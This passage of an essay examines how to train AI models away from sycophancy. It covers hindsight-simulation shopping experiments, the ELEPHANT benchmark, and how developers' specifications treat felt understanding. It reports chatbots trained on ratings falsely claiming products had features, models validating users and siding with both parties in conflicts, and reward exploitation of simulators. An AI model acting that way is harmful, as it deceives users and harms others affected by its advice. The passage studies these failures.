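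They also calculated a "true utility" for each choice. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest suitable product costs $600 scores 0.75.

As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose but their true utility fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer could choose from three televisions, none with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two had it, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. Satisfaction also rose and utility fell under immediate ratings in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

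The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots, which gave prewritten answers. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return it.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
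| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have found almost no difference between the chatbots and, if anything, would have chosen the worse one. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the second chatbot but not for the first. So immediate ratings can be informative when an assistant is honest, but training on them can remove that honesty.

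Personal advice is much harder to simulate than shopping, where the simulator can use a table of product specifications. It would have to predict how the sister would take an apology, and nearly all its information about her would come from the user. After several turns, the assistant's replies also influence what the user writes about her, so that information is no longer independent of the assistant. Liang and colleagues accept that situations with many stages will need more adaptive simulation.

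The assistant can't change the simulator's mistakes, but training can teach it to exploit them. If the simulator predicts that apologies always work, it will reward an assistant for sending a user back to apologize to a violent sister. RLVER's simulated users have the same weakness, because both methods treat one model's predictions as the real outcome.

RLHS also shows little sign of making a model more willing to disagree. After the shopping training, the researchers ran general tests without training the model further. The average score for avoiding false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700. Learning whether a television meets a requirement apparently teaches a model more about factual honesty than about resisting a user's opinion.

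### Rubrics and tests for sycophancy

Experts could instead write down what a good reply contains. Family counsellors might ask whether the assistant acknowledged that it had heard only one side, checked that the user was safe and suggested a next step. They could mark some replies themselves and have a language model use their rubric to mark the rest. This suits features visible in the text better than it suits felt understanding, because the user's expectations often don't appear in the conversation. A model trained on the rubric might also learn to add "Your sister may see this differently" to every reply without working out how she sees it.

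*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics of this kind to test for social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. It tests for four forms: validating the user's feelings, giving indirect guidance, accepting the user's framing of a problem, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is.

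For the first three, GPT-4o marks each reply as showing the behaviour (1) or not (0). The score is the average difference between the model's replies and human replies to the same messages:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_{\text{model},i}-s_{\text{human},i}\right)$$

GPT-4o's marks matched the majority verdict of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time for each form. The table gives the average results for 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice.

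| Behaviour | Models | People | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 72% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% | 0.63 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% | 0.28 |

The models also failed to challenge 86% of a separate set of statements that contained doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Cheng and colleagues also found that the human preference datasets they examined, which developers use for training, rewarded social sycophancy. So if a developer adds a test like this to the training process, it will often conflict with the ratings already used there.

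For the fourth form, the researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster blameless, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other person's point of view. The models could answer only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong. In 48% of cases, they told both people that they weren't in the wrong.

That rate partly reflects general leniency. If a model cleared 69% of all writers and its two verdicts on each conflict were independent, it would clear both people in $0.69^2 \approx 48\%$ of cases. A model might also clear both because it thinks neither did wrong, but the two permitted answers don't let it explain that. The rewritten posts can also introduce new excuses. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, the outing becomes "a much-needed night with my coworkers", and a reader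 might reasonably judge her less harshly. The test would be more informative if it also measured how well a model distinguishes people at fault from blameless ones, as Zhang and colleagues did for RLVER's reward.

Treating all four forms as faults would also penalise warmth. When a woman asked how to be more confident when making new friends, DeepSeek began by telling her that her feelings were completely normal. The researchers use this reply as an example of validation sycophancy, but they accept that validation can help in a case like this. An AI's agreement distorted people's judgement, but its warm style had no significant effect, so developers have more reason to discourage the last two forms (accepting a doubtful framing and siding with the user) than to discourage comfort.

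Developers also need to test the product that people use. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran an adapted version of ELEPHANT on four models. They tested each model through its ordinary web interface and through its application programming interface (API), the connection that software developers and most researchers use. The figures combine all four forms of sycophancy.

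| Model | API | Web interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four assistants were more sycophantic on the web, where the public uses them, than through the API. Companies often add instructions to their web interfaces, and instructions that ask for warmth could explain the difference, but the study can't identify the cause. DeepSeek was less sycophantic on the web, mainly because it cleared both sides of a conflict in 43% of cases there, compared with 82% through the API.

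A good result on one test may not predict a good result on another. Klem and Peters point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of agreement with factual claims and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. They add that Reddit's verdicts come from one online community and aren't moral truth.

### Asking about the rest of the user's life

Developers could ask users how satisfied they are with their relationships with other people. This might reveal harm that ratings of the assistant would not, such as the narrowing gap between how understood people feel by others and by an AI. But it would make a poor training target, because a user who leaves a controlling partner may be less satisfied with their social life for months, and an assistant rewarded for satisfaction would have an incentive to talk them out of leaving. Average satisfaction across thousands of users would have fewer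 problems as a warning sign.

The most direct evidence about welfare would come from a randomized rollout. The developer gives a new version of the assistant to randomly chosen users, leaves the others with the old one, and surveys both groups some weeks later about their health, judgement and relationships. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

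$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. A difference of 0.20, the size of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, takes about 390 people per group. A difference of 0.05 takes about 6,300. That would be expensive for a university but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Keeping people in the study is harder. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, 84% of the participants who talked with an AI completed all 12 conversations, but they earned a median of $12 an hour plus a $10 bonus for finishing. Unpaid users would probably drop out more often, and if one version of the assistant drives unhappy people away, the survey will make that version look better than it is.

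A rollout also produces one result for a whole version of the assistant, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply or conversation. A developer can use that result to decide whether to release the version, but not to identify which sentences harmed users. Comparing many rollouts could, however, show which of the quick signals predict whether users end up better off. If versions that score well on corrected summaries repeatedly leave users better off, and versions that score well on felt understanding don't, the developer has a reason to train on corrected summaries. With only a few versions, that pattern could appear by chance.

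### Choosing between two styles

Even with perfect measurements, a developer would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose a developer is choosing between two styles of reply, each scored from 0 to 1 for felt understanding and for later welfare. In this invented example, Style A scores 0.90 for felt understanding and 0.40 for later welfare, and Style B scores 0.70 and 0.65.

| Rule | Style A | Style B | Choice |
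|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise felt understanding | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 on the feeling and 0.2 on welfare | 0.80 | 0.69 | A |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.65 | 0.675 | B |
| Require at least 0.60 for the feeling, then maximise welfare | 0.40 | 0.65 | B |

With a weight of $w$ on the feeling and $1-w$ on welfare, style A wins when its lead in the feeling outweighs its deficit in welfare:

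$$0.20\,w > 0.25\,(1-w), \quad\text{so}\quad w > \frac{0.25}{0.45} \approx 0.56$$

A developer who moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore reverses the choice, perhaps without realizing it. The choice is less sensitive to the minimum, since any threshold up to 0.70 gives style B, though a higher one would rule it out.

The rule with a minimum is also less sensitive to errors in the estimate of style B's welfare. If the true figure were 0.59 instead of 0.65, equal weights would favour style A, but the rule with a minimum would still favour B. But once both styles pass the threshold, that rule depends entirely on the welfare score, so training would strongly reward exploiting any flaw in it. This is a serious risk when the score comes from a simulated future, which is easy to game.

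The practical reason to set a minimum for how understood users feel is that people who feel misunderstood by an assistant may ignore its advice, even when it is sound, or stop asking for it. But no study has established where the minimum should be.

### If adults prefer it, who should overrule them?

The strongest case against any of these alternatives is that users have already chosen. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic AI because it understood them best, not because its advice was more useful, so many of them may have known what they were choosing. Adults are free to confide in a friend who always takes their side. A developer who trains that quality out of an assistant seems paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good.

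A company also can't easily know what is good for each of its users. On a given evening, some will need comfort more than advice. The average harms researchers have found so far are small, except for the effects on people's judgement of their own conflicts.

Part of this objection confuses not promoting something with forbidding it. If a developer stops rewarding felt understanding, users can still ask for sympathy, or even for a one-sided pep talk. Every assistant also has some training target, and the company chooses that target whether it uses a thumbs-up button or a welfare survey. But people tend to accept an assistant's default behavior, so the developer still has to justify that default.

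One justification is that people may choose differently in the moment than they would on reflection. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study gave both chatbots almost the same rating until they learned what they had bought. Users may also mistake a flattering reply for a neutral one, in which case those who wanted an impartial opinion didn't get what they chose. Cheng and colleagues point out that this mistake is hard to notice from a single answer, because it takes a comparison with what the assistant would have told the other person.

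This is persuasive when the user lacks a fact, but less so when they have all the facts and still want comfort. The shoppers had a stated requirement that the product either met or didn't. The user with the sister has no such specification for a good family life. If a developer has to guess what the user would want on reflection, the guess may be the developer's own opinion. Asking users again later avoids some of this problem, because they still judge for themselves. A welfare survey depends more on the researchers' idea of a good life.

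Another justification is that the user isn't the only person affected. The sister has no say in how the assistant is trained, but its advice may end her relationship with her sibling. If she consults an assistant too, ELEPHANT's results suggest it may well tell her that she did nothing wrong either. Each would then have what looks like an independent opinion in their favour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest this would make both less willing to repair the relationship than if the assistant had disapproved of their behaviour.

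Yet friends and lawyers take sides all the time, and few people think they should stop because the other party might suffer. The user also makes the final decision about the sister. This argument is a reason to discourage automatic agreement in conflicts, especially when millions of people consult the same few systems. But someone who is grieving or afraid of an operation harms nobody by wanting to feel understood, so the argument doesn't justify limiting comfort for them.

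User settings might satisfy both sides by letting people choose between candour and support, but if most people prefer an AI that agrees with them, those most at risk may be the ones who turn candour off. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps to tell users which style they are getting, prompt them to reflect, or warn them about later effects. A choice made before a quarrel might also reflect what people want better than one made during it, but that is untested.

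A "candid" setting may not change much if training has already taught the assistant to agree. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to please simulated users who wanted validation, it became more willing to excuse everyone, including people who asked to be told if they were wrong. Settings also don't help the sister, who can't choose which one the user selects.

### What developers say they aim for

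OpenAI takes up the same tension in its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026. The new version rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It describes care as including attention to the circumstances of everyone affected, which would cover the sister.

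The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to felt understanding. OpenAI writes there that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities matter most. It also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because this replaces the user's judgement with the model's own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, the model can mention that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision.

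In the sister example, an assistant following this approach would point out that the row was only last night and ask whether the user expects to feel the same next week. If the user thought it over and still wanted to cut contact, the assistant would respect that. Rewarding an assistant for how understood people feel right after a reply fits badly with this aim, since that feeling is close to the immediate approval that OpenAI warns against.

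The guidance on warmth has also changed. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October update removed much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz regrets the loss of the material on kindness and loving humanity, which he argues is not just a matter of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A user who has reflected and still wants only to hear that they were right is a harder case than the angry email, which is fairly easy.

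Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. When Anthropic trained against sycophancy in relationship advice, it scored replies against its own written principles rather than users' reactions. The company therefore ultimately decides what a good reply is, so the autonomy objection applies fully to this approach.

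A developer's stated aims don't guarantee how its models behave. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully meet its new Spec, according to the company, and that it is exploring new training methods. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, gives the example of the GPT-4o update, which was sycophantic even though OpenAI's specification prohibited sycophancy. A description of good behaviour also leaves open how much weight users' ratings get in training. In the example of the two styles, that weight decided which one won.
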